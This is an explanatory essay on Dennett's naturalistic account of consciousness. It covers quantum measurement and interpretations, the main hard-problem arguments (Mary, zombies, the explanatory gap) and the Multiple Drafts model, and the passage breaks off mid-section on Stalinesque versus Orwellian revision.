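# Dennett's naturalistic account of consciousness, quantum physics and the hard problem

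## Physicalism, experience and the quantum ideas needed

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that consciousness is the activity of ordinary brain processes, and that science can eventually explain all of it. His critics reply that even a complete account of what the brain does would not explain why any of that activity comes with experience. Philosophers call this the hard problem. A smaller group of physicists and philosophers suspects that quantum physics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and below, can supply what is missing. Some hope it will explain experience, and others hope it will allow for free will.

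### Physicalism and experience

Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blanks, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in a dot somewhere. Similarly, physicalists hold that no world could match ours in every physical detail but contain one fewer headache. This dependence is called supervenience. Many philosophers think it is too weak to define physicalism, because a dualist (someone who takes mind and matter to be distinct) could also hold that brain states necessarily bring mental states with them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls physicalism a near-universal position in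 cognitive science and philosophy, which is fair for cognitive science but understates the dissent among philosophers.

Much of the case for physicalism rests on causal closure, the claim that physical facts alone determine every physical event that has a cause, or determine its chance of happening. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, gives the example of a moving arm. The muscle fibres contract because of electrochemical activity in the nerves, which comes from earlier activity in the motor cortex, and every cause in the chain seems to be physical. Biology is not closed in this way, because biological events can have non-biological causes, such as the meteorite that helped to kill the dinosaurs.

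Closure is an empirical claim, and conservation laws alone do not establish it. Descartes's physics conserved the amount of motion but not its direction, so a mind could have changed the direction of particles without breaking any law. Newtonian physics left room for special mental forces. According to Papineau, scientists came to accept closure mainly because more than a century of research in physiology and molecular biology found no sign, in cells or brains, of any force beyond the ordinary ones.

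Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass. If the movement already has a full physical cause, then the thirst either is part of that cause (or consists in it), has no effect, or is a second sufficient cause that is always present as well. Papineau rejects the last option because no one can suggest a mechanism that would make the two causes always occur together. A few philosophers have accepted that conscious states have no effects, including Frank Jackson in 1982 and David Chalmers in 1996. Physicalists identify the thirst with something in the brain, or with something that the brain's physical properties make up.

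A functional explanation tells how a thing does its job. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms, breaks a circuit and turns the heating off. These steps fully explain how the device controls the temperature. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes an argument, which it links to Dennett, that explains a person in the same way. A future neuroscientist measures the complete state of someone's brain as that person looks at a red rose. From this state and the laws of physics, the neuroscientist correctly predicts that the person's vocal cords will shortly produce a sentence about the beautiful redness of red. On the physicalist view, nothing then remains to explain.

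Critics think phenomenal consciousness, or experience as it feels to the one who has it, remains unexplained. A chemist born without a sense of smell could learn which molecules from coffee reach the nose, which receptors respond and why people then walk to the kitchen, and still not know what coffee smells like. Thomas Nagel's well-known version of the point concerns bats, which find their way by echo. Allori and Bricmont (2025) retell it in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, explaining that a person can guess by analogy how red looks to someone else but has no such analogy for a bat's echolocation. Both sides can accept these examples but disagree about whether the chemist lacks a fact that physics leaves out, or only a way of recognising a fact that physics already covers.

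### Superposition and the Born rule

The rose argument assumed that a complete brain state and the laws of physics yield a definite prediction. Quantum mechanics complicates that assumption, and a system with just two distinguishable states is enough to show how. An electron's spin, which a measurement along a given line always finds either "up" or "down", is an example. Physicists write the two states |0> and |1>. The electron can also be in a superposition of them,

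a|0> + b|1>,

where a and b are the amplitudes of the two alternatives. Amplitudes can be negative, or complex numbers. The Born rule gives the chance of each outcome as the squared size of its amplitude. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 the chances are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Of 1,000 electrons in this state, about 360 will give 0 and about 640 will give 1.

Electrons in this superposition behave differently from a group in which 360 were in state |0> all along and the rest in state |1>. The difference appears after an operation that turns |0> into (|0> + |1>)/√2 and |1> into (|0> − |1>)/√2. Each electron in the group would then have a 0.5 chance of giving 0. For the superposition, the amplitudes add before they are squared, so the amplitude of |0> becomes (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or about 0.99, and the chance of 0 is 0.98. If b had been −0.8, the original chances would still have been 0.36 and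 0.64, but the chance of 0 after the operation would be only 0.02. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and experimenters use it to identify a superposition.

### The measurement problem

While no one measures the electron, its state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so the present state and the forces at work fix the state at any later time. Chance enters through a separate textbook rule for measurement, under which the state jumps to one of the alternatives with probabilities given by the Born rule. Physicists call this jump collapse. Allori and Bricmont ask why a theory should need two laws of change, and why measurements, which are physical processes like any other, should have their own law.

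The trouble becomes plain once the measuring device is itself treated as a quantum system. The Schrödinger equation is linear, meaning that it carries each part of a superposition forward as if the other part were absent. A device that reads "0" for an electron in |0> and "1" for an electron in |1> must therefore end up, for the electron above, in the joint state

0.6|0>|reads 0> + 0.8|1>|reads 1>.

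Both readings remain, and the equation has no step that removes one. Yet experimenters only ever see one. The measurement problem is how to reconcile the equation with single, apparently random outcomes.

The joint state is also an example of entanglement. The electron and device together have a definite quantum state, but we cannot describe it by assigning a separate state to each.

### Decoherence

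Air molecules, light and heat radiation act on an electron much as the device does. *Quantum Decoherence* (Schlosshauer, 2019) starts from the observation that real systems are never completely isolated. They become entangled with their surroundings, and the joint state takes the form a|0>|E0> + b|1>|E1>, where E0 and E1 are the states of the surroundings corresponding to each alternative. The more E0 and E1 overlap, the more interference remains visible. The overlap ranges from 0, when the two states are perfectly distinguishable, to 1, when they are identical.

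In the running example, the chance of getting 0 after the mixing operation is 0.5 + 0.48 × overlap, where 0.48 is 0.6 × 0.8. With full overlap it is 0.98, as before. At an overlap of one half it falls to 0.74, and at zero it is 0.5, the same as for a group of electrons that are each in either |0> or |1>. This loss of observable interference is called decoherence, and it happens whether or not anyone looks at the surroundings. For example, a particle that passes through two slits loses its interference pattern if stray molecules bounce off it in ways that differ between the slits. Decoherence is extremely fast in large objects, and calculations for the brain give short times too, though how short is disputed.

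Decoherence explains why no one sees interference between a live cat and a dead one, but not why someone who opens the box finds only one of them. The joint state still contains both terms, with the same amplitudes, and in principle a measurement on the electron and its surroundings together could still reveal the interference. Schlosshauer gives two reasons why decoherence cannot solve the measurement problem. First, decoherence is just Schrödinger evolution, which never removes a term. Second, the mathematics that makes the electron on its own look like an ordinary either-or case gives statistics for measurement results, so it assumes that measurements have results. A tossed coin under a cup would show the same statistics as the decohered electron, but the coin has already landed on one side, while nothing in decoherence theory would give the electron a single result. *The Quantum Measurement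 Problem* (2025), a review of recent work, concludes that the Born rule also leaves the single result unexplained, although it predicts the pattern over many runs.

### Which interpretations contain real chance

Whether quantum physics has shown that the world is indeterministic, as people often think, depends on how one fills in the missing step.

Collapse theories treat the jump as a real event. In the best known, due to Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, collapses happen spontaneously and at random, by a law of nature that does not refer to observers. Chance is fundamental here: someone who knew everything about the electron beforehand could still give only the probabilities, 0.36 and 0.64. Such theories depart slightly from standard quantum mechanics, so experiments can test them. The tests are hard because collapse should be noticeable in large objects, which also decohere quickly, and decoherence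 destroys interference in much the same way. When Schlosshauer reviewed the field in 2019, no experiment had produced superpositions large enough to rule collapse theories out.

The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957, keeps the Schrödinger equation and drops collapse. Blackshaw's *Many minds, not many worlds, constitute quantum reality* describes the universe as branching, with the cat alive in one branch and dead in another. Nothing random happens in the universe as a whole, because the equation determines that both outcomes occur. The difficulty for this view is explaining what a chance of 0.36 can mean when both outcomes are certain to happen.

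The de Broglie–Bohm theory also has no collapse, and it has only one world. Particles always have exact positions, and the wave function, the mathematical object that carries the amplitudes, guides them by a deterministic law, so their starting positions determine every outcome. The theory needs probabilities because nobody knows those positions. If they are initially distributed according to the squared size of the wave function, the law preserves that distribution, and the theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Better instruments would not remove this ignorance, because the particles of any instrument obey the same statistics. Allori and Bricmont therefore insist on distinguishing determinism from predictability. The weather may be deterministic and still be unpredictable in practice, but in the de Broglie–Bohm theory the ignorance is also permanent.

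*Wszechświat pełen zagadek. Przełomowa ankieta ujawnia podziały wśród fizyków w fundamentalnych kwestiach* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports a large American Physical Society survey that found physicists divided over how to interpret quantum mechanics. *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* (Wogan, 2026) reports that an experiment that might count against de Broglie–Bohm was still disputed in June 2026. Anyone who begins an argument about the mind with "since quantum physics has refuted determinism" is therefore relying on a collapse theory, or something like it, and ought to say so.

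Real chance would not by itself breach causal closure. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, criticise the philosopher Jaegwon Kim for equating closure with determinism, and Papineau's version of the principle requires only that physical causes fix either an outcome or its probability. A non-physical will that influenced an outcome would presumably have to change its probability, which closure forbids. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular, because a non-physical source might choose each result while the totals still matched the predictions of quantum theory, and calling the results merely random assumes physicalism. The objection does show that statistics cannot rule out such a source. A long enough series of trials would reveal a will that changed a probability from 0.36 to 0.40, but one that always kept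 to 0.36 would leave no trace in the statistics, so they give no reason to believe in it either.

### Trivial and special quantum effects

The brain contains quantum events, since its molecules, like all molecules, hold together by quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), the presence of quantum events in the brain is beyond reasonable doubt, but it is controversial whether they matter for the brain activity that goes with mental life.

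Researchers in quantum biology call the everyday involvement of quantum physics in biology "trivial", but they differ on what counts as non-trivial. *Quantum physics meets biology* (2009) includes any long-lived, long-range or many-particle coherence (superposition that can still produce interference), any explicit use of entanglement, and cases in which a single photon or spin triggers a large-scale effect. In *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, Wiseman and Eisert (2007) suggest, half-seriously, that a non-trivial effect is one that would convince a biologist to take an advanced course in quantum mechanics. Usage also varies for tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier that it classically lacks the energy to cross. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) lists tunnelling with coherence and entanglement among the phenomena that might play a non-trivial role, while Wiseman and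 Eisert exempt proton tunnelling from their scepticism as a real or at least plausible effect.

In the debate about consciousness, a special quantum effect is a long-lived superposition, entanglement or collapse that plays some part in thought. The scale of the effect matters as well as its duration. Wiseman and Eisert, who doubt that the brain is a quantum computer, point out that many small quantum parts with no coherence between them compute no better than a classical machine. Evidence of a quantum effect inside one protein would therefore not be enough to show that thinking is a quantum process.

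### Three separate questions

Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, open with the remark that a purely algorithmic and deterministic picture seems to leave little room for qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks) and free will. They connect this with the popularity of the word "quantum" in the study of the brain. The remark is a fair description of the appeal, and it runs together three questions that need separate answers:

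- Does the brain use special quantum effects?
- Does quantum chance help anyone to act freely?
- Would either of these explain why there is experience?

Suppose an experiment shows that entangled atomic nuclei in the brain influence whether certain neurons fire, and so whether a person at a café orders cake or ice cream. If the de Broglie–Bohm theory is true, the starting positions of the particles had already determined what the person would order, and no real chance was involved. If a collapse theory is true, there may have been a real 36 per cent chance of cake, but this would not show that the person had any more control over the result than over the roll of a die. A theory of this effect would describe nuclei, amplitudes and firing neurons, and someone who had wondered why firing neurons should produce any taste could wonder the same about the nuclei. Allori and Bricmont make this last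 point against Roger Penrose's quantum account of the mind, arguing that even if it were correct, quantum mechanics would still lie wholly on the objective side of the gap between physical description and sensation.

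## The hard problem and the arguments behind it

Someone who knew exactly which neurons fired when the café customer ate the cake could still ask why the firing produces any taste. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, named this the hard problem and contrasted it with a group of "easy" ones. The easy problems are to explain how a system

- discriminates and categorises stimuli, and reacts to them
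- integrates information
- reports its mental states
- gains access to its own internal states
- focuses attention
- controls its behaviour deliberately
- differs between waking and sleep.

These problems are only relatively "easy". Chalmers guessed that the details would take a century or two to work out, but researchers know what an answer would look like. Each problem concerns a function, in the broad sense of a causal role in producing behaviour. To explain a function, researchers only need to find the mechanism that performs it, like the bending metal strip in the thermostat.

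Experience seems different, as Chalmers illustrates by comparing it with the gene. Suppose a biologist has explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who objects that this doesn't explain how DNA can be a gene has misunderstood the word, because a gene is whatever does that job. Now suppose a neuroscientist has explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information. Someone who asks why any of this feels like something does not seem to have misunderstood anything.

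The same question arises for particular theories. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that consciousness depends on oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex, which might bind an object's colour and shape together. Bernard Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace", where many specialised processes can use it. If both theories are right, we know how the brain binds and broadcasts information, but not why either process should come with experience.

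One objection is that people once thought the same about life. Dennett has suggested that a vitalist, who believed that living things need a special vital force, could have insisted on a "hard problem" of life that would remain after biologists had explained every biological function. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, answers that vitalists instead doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform functions such as growth and reproduction. Their doubts faded when biochemistry showed that they could. This seems historically right, but it shows only that people take experience to be more than a set of functions, and they could be wrong.

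In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) calls the hard problem a chimera that distracts researchers from the better question of what happens once something has entered consciousness. He expects the hard problem to disappear piece by piece as scientists work out what each conscious content causes, enables or changes. The five arguments below are meant to show that this work would leave something unexplained.

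### Structure and dynamics

Physics describes how things are arranged in space and time and how they affect one another. An electron's charge, for example, enters physical theory only through what it does, such as repelling other electrons. Chalmers builds an argument on this:

1. Physical accounts explain only structure and dynamics (how things are arranged, how they change and what they cause).
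2. Explaining structure and dynamics is not enough to explain experience.
3. So no physical account can explain experience.

The conclusion that physicalism is false requires the further premise that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical. If the argument works, better neuroscience will not help, because new discoveries will also be about structure and dynamics.

Dennett rejects premise 2. He must then hold that an experience is nothing more than what it does, which most people find hard to believe of their own pain. Chalmers also accuses him of assuming this from the start, by treating what people say about their experience as the main thing to explain. Dennett answers that introspection misleads people here, a claim that is part of his denial of qualia.

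Another reply is that matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe and that helps make up experience. Premise 1 may then be true of physics as we know it, but experience need not be separate from matter. Physicalists who give this reply have to attribute to matter something that no experiment has found, and their view comes close to panprotopsychism.

Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have raised a more technical difficulty for Chalmers's structure-and-dynamics argument. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but also defines spatial terms by their role in causing experiences of space. A truth about space could then trivially imply a truth about experience, contrary to the argument. In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism About Space*, Roelofs shows that a small change to the premise avoids this, so the difficulty threatens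 Chalmers's wording more than his main idea.

### The bat and the explanatory gap

Nagel's article of 1974, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, supplied what is now the standard description of experience: for any conscious creature, there is something it is like to be it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a creature that shares a bat's point of view, or one close to it, can know what the bat's experience is like.
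2. Physical science makes progress by leaving particular points of view behind. A blind physicist can understand lightning completely as an electrical discharge.
3. So the methods of physical science lead away from what the bat's experience is like.

Nagel did not conclude that physicalism is false, only that nobody yet understood how it could be true.

Physicalists can reply that a point of view belongs to the way someone knows a fact, not to the fact itself. If Anna says "I am hungry" and Ben says "Anna is hungry", they report the same fact. A bat might likewise know a state of its brain by being in it, while a zoologist knows the same state from measurements. This reply accepts premise 1 but denies that science misses any fact. It requires physicalists to accept little more than that some ways of knowing are open only to creatures with the right kind of brain. They still have to explain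 why the two ways of knowing seem to reveal such different things.

DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, consider the opposite response, accepting that some facts are first-personal. They point out that Chalmers's remedy, adding phenomenal properties to the list of basic properties, still describes the world from no one's point of view. But anyone who accepts first-personal facts must give up one of three common assumptions: that there is only one world, that all its facts fit together, or that facts hold absolutely rather than relative to a subject. That is a much bigger change than the physicalist's reply requires.

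In 1983 Joseph Levine gave the explanatory gap its name. He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres:

1. Molecular motion explains heat because it accounts for everything that heat does.
2. Pain does things too, such as making people pull their hands away, but it also feels a certain way.
3. The firing of nerve fibres accounts for what pain does, but not for how it feels.
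4. So even if pain is the firing of nerve fibres, the feeling remains unexplained.

Levine did not reject physicalism either. The gap he described is in our understanding, and on its own it does not show that pain and nerve activity are different things.

Physicalists often reply that identities do not need explaining, a view Chalmers finds in Papineau's work. Once we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, we do not ask why the two were always in the same room. This reply challenges the idea behind step 4 that a true identity should make the feeling intelligible. Chalmers objects that the other identities in science follow from more basic facts. Given a complete physical description of the world, he argues, an ideal reasoner could work out which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain, and conclude that water is H2O. No such reasoning shows that pain is nerve activity, so physicalists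 must accept that identity as basic, whereas the basic connections elsewhere in science are laws of nature between different things. Pain would be less of an exception than it seems if Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker are right that even the facts about water cannot be deduced in this way.

### Mary

In 1982, Frank Jackson tried to show from a gap in knowledge that some facts about the world are not physical. He imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. One day she leaves and sees something red.

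1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. She does not know all the facts about it, because she learns a new one when she sees red.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

The idea is older than Mary. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the atoms in ammonia but could not deduce its smell. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist, was a partial real-life case. He studied the physiology of colour vision but had no working cones in his eyes and saw no colours.

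David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow rejected premise 2 by arguing that Mary gains the abilities to recognise, imagine and remember red but learns no fact. Similarly, someone who knows all the physics of bicycles learns no new fact about them by learning to ride one. The weak point of this reply is that Mary also seems to learn something that could be true or false, which an ability cannot be. On seeing a tomato she may think, "So this is what other people see", and she would be mistaken if someone had secretly put colour-shifting lenses in her eyes.

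Other physicalists grant that Mary gains knowledge but deny that the conclusion follows. On their view, she acquires a new concept and uses it to think about a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone may know that George Orwell fought in Spain and only later learn that Eric Blair did, although these are the same fact because Orwell was Blair. The comparison is imperfect because people usually connect the two names with different properties, such as writing certain novels and attending a certain school. If Mary's new concept also picks out the brain state by a further property, such as how it feels, then Jackson can ask whether she knew about that property while in her room. The reply therefore works only if her new concept, unlike ordinary ones, does not pick out the brain state by a further property.

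Dennett denies that Mary is ignorant in the first place. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana, and she notices the trick at once because she has already worked out how blue and yellow things would affect her. Dennett thinks people find this absurd because they imagine Mary knowing a great deal when they should imagine her knowing everything.

Dennett later developed the point with RoboMary, a robot that has black-and-white cameras but belongs to a model that normally sees in colour. RoboMary knows exactly how her model processes colour, so she writes software that adds the correct colour codes to her camera images. Critics may say that she has simply given herself the experience, so Dennett describes a second version in which a lock prevents her from using colour codes. RoboMary builds a complete simulation of an unlocked robot and works out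 the state that a red tomato would put it in, including all the ways it would then react. She adjusts herself to match that state without ever processing red. When someone removes the lock, nothing about the tomato surprises her.

Like Lewis and Nemirow, Dennett rejects premise 2, but he also has to say that someone who has all the right reactions to red, and could predict every one of them, thereby knows what red is like. Jackson's argument was meant to cast doubt on that claim. The RoboMary thought experiment shows that Dennett's view can account for Mary's story consistently. It also shows that our sense that Mary would be surprised is weak evidence, because no one has ever known all the physical facts. But it will not persuade someone who doubts that having the right reactions is enough for this knowledge.

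Jackson himself later gave up the argument's conclusion. In 1982 he had accepted that qualia have no physical effects, which means the felt redness plays no part in making Mary say she has learned something. It is then hard to see why her saying so should count as evidence for qualia. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, cites Dennett's work and a 2003 paper by Jackson as examples of psychological explanations of why people wrongly believe that Mary learns a new fact.

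### Zombies

A zombie, in this debate, is a being physically identical to a conscious person, down to the last molecule, but with no experience at all. It walks, talks and complains of headaches just as the person does. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, or that they could exist under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers needs only the claim that a world of them is possible in the widest sense:

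1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

The third premise follows from the meaning of physicalism, which rules out a world physically identical to ours but without conscious experiences such as headaches. The philosopher Saul Kripke expressed the point by saying that after making all the physical things, God would have had more work to do to make people conscious.

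Dennett attacks premise 1. He says that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not done so, because they leave out most of what a zombie would have to do. It would monitor its own states, notice that it was doing so, remember its childhood and write books about the mystery of consciousness. According to Dennett, imagining all this without consciousness is like imagining an unhealthy body in which every organ works perfectly. The comparison is fair only if consciousness consists of such activities, as health consists of the proper working of the body. Anyone who uses it to show that zombies are inconceivable must first defend that view of consciousness.

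The physicist Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, takes the other side. He thinks we can imagine the same material history with different experiences, or none, without contradicting anything we know about physics. But he admits a serious difficulty. If the physical account is complete without consciousness, then consciousness has no effects, and it is strange that it suits our needs so well. Natural selection could not have favoured animals that found burns painful over animals that found them pleasant if the feelings made no difference to what the animals did. The point goes back to William James and is a strong objection to combining the zombie argument with causal closure.

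Premise 2 faces a different objection, that conceivability does not establish possibility. It seems conceivable that water is not H2O, but if water *is* H2O, nothing could be water without being H2O. Zombies might be impossible in the same way, even though no amount of thought would reveal it. Chalmers replies that people who try to conceive of water without H2O are conceiving of a possible world in which some other liquid that looks like water fills the lakes, and their only mistake is to call it water. Such a mistake is much harder to find in the case of zombies, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Physicalists who reject premise 2 therefore have to accept a necessary link between brain and experience that is unlike familiar cases such as water and H2O.

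Much also depends on how strictly "conceivable" is defined. A schoolchild may find it conceivable that 1,023 is prime, but it equals 3 × 341. To make premise 2 plausible, Chalmers requires that an idea survive ideal reflection, so that not even a perfect reasoner could rule it out. But this makes premise 1 harder to establish, since no one has a complete physical description of a brain, let alone the ability to think it through. Keith Frankish has also reversed the argument. It seems just as conceivable that a purely physical duplicate of a person is conscious. If that is possible, then the physical facts are enough for consciousness, and physicalism about consciousness is true. Chalmers's supporters need a reason to trust his thought experiment more than Frankish's.

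### The phenomenal concept strategy

Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something and that people can conceive of zombies. Some hope to explain both through phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use to think about their experiences from the inside. They argue that people would find an explanatory gap even if experiences were nothing but brain states.

Chalmers describes several versions. Brian Loar held that phenomenal concepts are recognitional, like the concept someone has of a kind of cactus they can pick out on sight but know nothing else about. The difference, for Loar, is that a phenomenal concept refers to the experience directly. Christopher Hill suggested that phenomenal and physical concepts belong to separate mental faculties, so we should expect no reasoning to lead from one to the other. John Perry and others compared phenomenal concepts to words such as "now". Someone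 can know the entire railway timetable without knowing whether the train is leaving now, but not because the timetable omits a fact about trains. Papineau proposed that a phenomenal concept contains a sample of the experience, much as quotation marks contain the word they mention. On his view, Mary lacked the phenomenal concept of red in her room because she had no sample of the experience to put in it.

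*The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, a defence by Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, argues that however much physical information people receive, they will always be able to think that all of it might be true while *this* feeling is absent. If the way phenomenal concepts work explains that thought, the thought does not show that feelings are non-physical.

Chalmers argues that no version can succeed. Let C be whatever special feature our phenomenal concepts are supposed to have.

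1. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack C, then physical facts do not explain C.
2. If we cannot, then zombies as we conceive of them have C. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so C does not explain our situation.
3. So either physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain the gap.

The second premise is more controversial. Chalmers supports it with Zombie Mary, who also leaves a black-and-white room. She can then sort red things from green ones and think "I am in this state now". But since there is nothing it is like to be her, she does not seem to make Mary's discovery.

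Katalin Balog has suggested that a zombie's word "consciousness" refers to one of its brain states, so that its statements about consciousness are as true as ours. Chalmers asks us to picture two zombies arguing over whether they are conscious in any sense beyond the functional one. He finds it plausible that the one who denies it is right, whereas a physicalist who follows Balog has to side with the other. Chalmers grants that philosophers dispute such judgements, so he also uses the case of Zombie Mary. Murillo-Lara objects that the comparison is unfair because zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. On this view, if sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies cannot show whether C explains our situation. Papineau accepts the dilemma and remains a physicalist. That position is consistent, but if physical facts do not explain C, physicalists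 have only moved the gap from experience to the concepts of experience, and they need some other reason to think such gaps are harmless.

Chalmers's claim about Zombie Mary rests on the same sort of intuition as the original arguments, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who already distrusts them. But at best, the strategy shows that physicalists should expect a gap, so the positive case for physicalism still has to come from elsewhere, mainly from causal closure.

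### What philosophers and other people think

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the views of professional philosophers in 2020. PhilPapers invited 7,685 of them, most in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. The percentages below include those who only leaned towards an answer.

| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | 1,733 |
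| Zombies | Inconceivable 16.4%, conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4% | about 1,600 |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8% | about 1,000 |

The share of respondents who accepted the hard problem was nearly twice the share who rejected physicalism. Fewer people answered the question about the hard problem, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many physicalists accept the hard problem. Three in ten respondents agreed with Dennett that there is no hard problem. The most popular view of zombies was that they are conceivable but impossible, which is what defenders of phenomenal concepts usually say. Philosophers who had also taken part in 2009 had moved slightly towards the view that zombies are possible.

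A newer survey, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), asked members of the public the same questions about consciousness and digestion. Participants generally treated digestion as physical, but their judgements about consciousness were mixed. In *Consciousness isn't "hard"—it's human psychology that makes it so!*, Berent (2024) reports experiments in which people in some scenarios regarded consciousness as something that happens in the brain. She also links the intuitions behind the hard problem to psychological biases and concludes that these intuitions are not a reliable guide to what consciousness is. A biased intuition can still be correct, so her results do not refute any of the arguments, but they weaken premises that rest mostly on intuition, such as the claim that Mary learns a new fact.

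## Dennett's account of how brains produce a stream of experience

Dennett set out his positive account of consciousness, the Multiple Drafts model, in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained* and in the 1992 article *Time and the Observer*, written with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. Much of the argument for the model concerns when someone becomes conscious of a thing, and whether that question always has an answer.

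### The Cartesian theatre

Descartes thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain, where they affected an immaterial mind. In *Consciousness Explained*, a 2004 interview named after the book, Dennett told Frankish that later materialists gave up the immaterial mind but kept the idea of a special place in the brain that a signal must enter before the person is conscious of it. Dennett calls this place the Cartesian theatre.

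Dennett has two objections to the idea of a "Cartesian theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. First, we would still have to explain how that observer is conscious. Second, anatomists have found no such place. Different regions process colour, shape and motion, and they work at different speeds.

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that materialists assume such a theatre whenever they ask exactly when a sight or sound becomes conscious, though few would say they believe in one. For example, light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process light. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner for a sound than for a light, which is about the time sound takes to travel 10 metres. A flash and a bang from 10 metres away should therefore "arrive" together, if arrival is measured by the button press. Inside the brain, however, the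 flash might reach one region first and the bang another. Unless a stimulus becomes conscious by reaching one particular region, the order of arrival cannot settle which the person experiences first.

### The Multiple Drafts model

The model replaces the theatre with the following steps:

1. Many processes work in parallel on signals from the senses. Each fixes some content, such as "red", "moving left" or "a face", at its own place and time.
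2. Once a process has fixed a content, no central observer has to detect it again. Other processes use it, add to it or overwrite it over some hundreds of milliseconds.
3. No finishing line marks where a content becomes conscious. Some contents soon die out, while others have lasting effects on memory, speech and action.
4. A probe, such as a question, draws a report from the contents available at that moment. An earlier or later probe might draw a different report, and none of them is the definitive version.

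The name "Multiple Drafts" comes from writing. When an author emails successive drafts of a paper to colleagues, the paper may have most of its influence before a journal prints it, and the choice of which draft to call the real text becomes arbitrary.

The model also depends on distinguishing when something happens in the brain from the time it represents. Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British troops fought in 1815 because they had not heard that a peace treaty had been signed two weeks earlier. Suppose a commander in Calcutta hears of the battle five days before he hears of the treaty. He can still tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. Brain signals carry no dates, but Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that the brain could work out the order from the signals' contents, much as a film editor slides a soundtrack along until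 it fits the pictures.

### Colour phi and the cutaneous rabbit

If two small spots flash one after the other a short distance apart, people see a single spot move. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this and published the result in 1976. In the version that Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss, a red spot comes on and a green one follows 200 milliseconds later. People report seeing the red spot move towards the second position and abruptly turn green about halfway. This effect, known as colour phi, is puzzling because the brain cannot register green until the green spot has flashed, yet people seem to see the colour change before the spot reaches the second position.

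Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described a similar effect on the skin in 1972. A machine taps someone's arm, say five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. The person feels evenly spaced taps travelling up the arm, as if a small animal were hopping along it, so the effect became known as the cutaneous rabbit. From the second tap onwards, the taps seem to be past the wrist. But if the machine stops after the five wrist taps, the person feels all five at the wrist. The later taps must somehow affect where the earlier ones seem to have been.

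On the Multiple Drafts model, separate processes register the red spot, the green spot and the motion, and others combine these into the conclusion that a red spot moved and turned green. This conclusion replaces any earlier ones before the person can report them. In the rabbit illusion, the brain registers the number of taps and how far they spread, and settles on the simple but mistaken interpretation that they were evenly spaced.

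Goodman supposed that the brain fills in the spot's missing positions. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this is unnecessary, because there is no inner audience to look at them. In their view, the brain only has to conclude that the spot moved for the person to seem to have seen it move. Anyone who thinks that seeing motion involves more than this conclusion will disagree, and that disagreement leads to Dennett's denial of qualia.

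### Revised experience or revised memory

Someone who believes that experience has an exact starting time can explain colour phi in two ways. On what Dennett and Kinsbourne call the Stalinesque account, after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the experience, adds the motion and then presents the edited version. The person remembers this experience correctly. On the Orwellian account, named after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite the records, the person is first conscious of a stationary red spot and then of a stationary green one. A false memory of motion almost immediately replaces both experiences.

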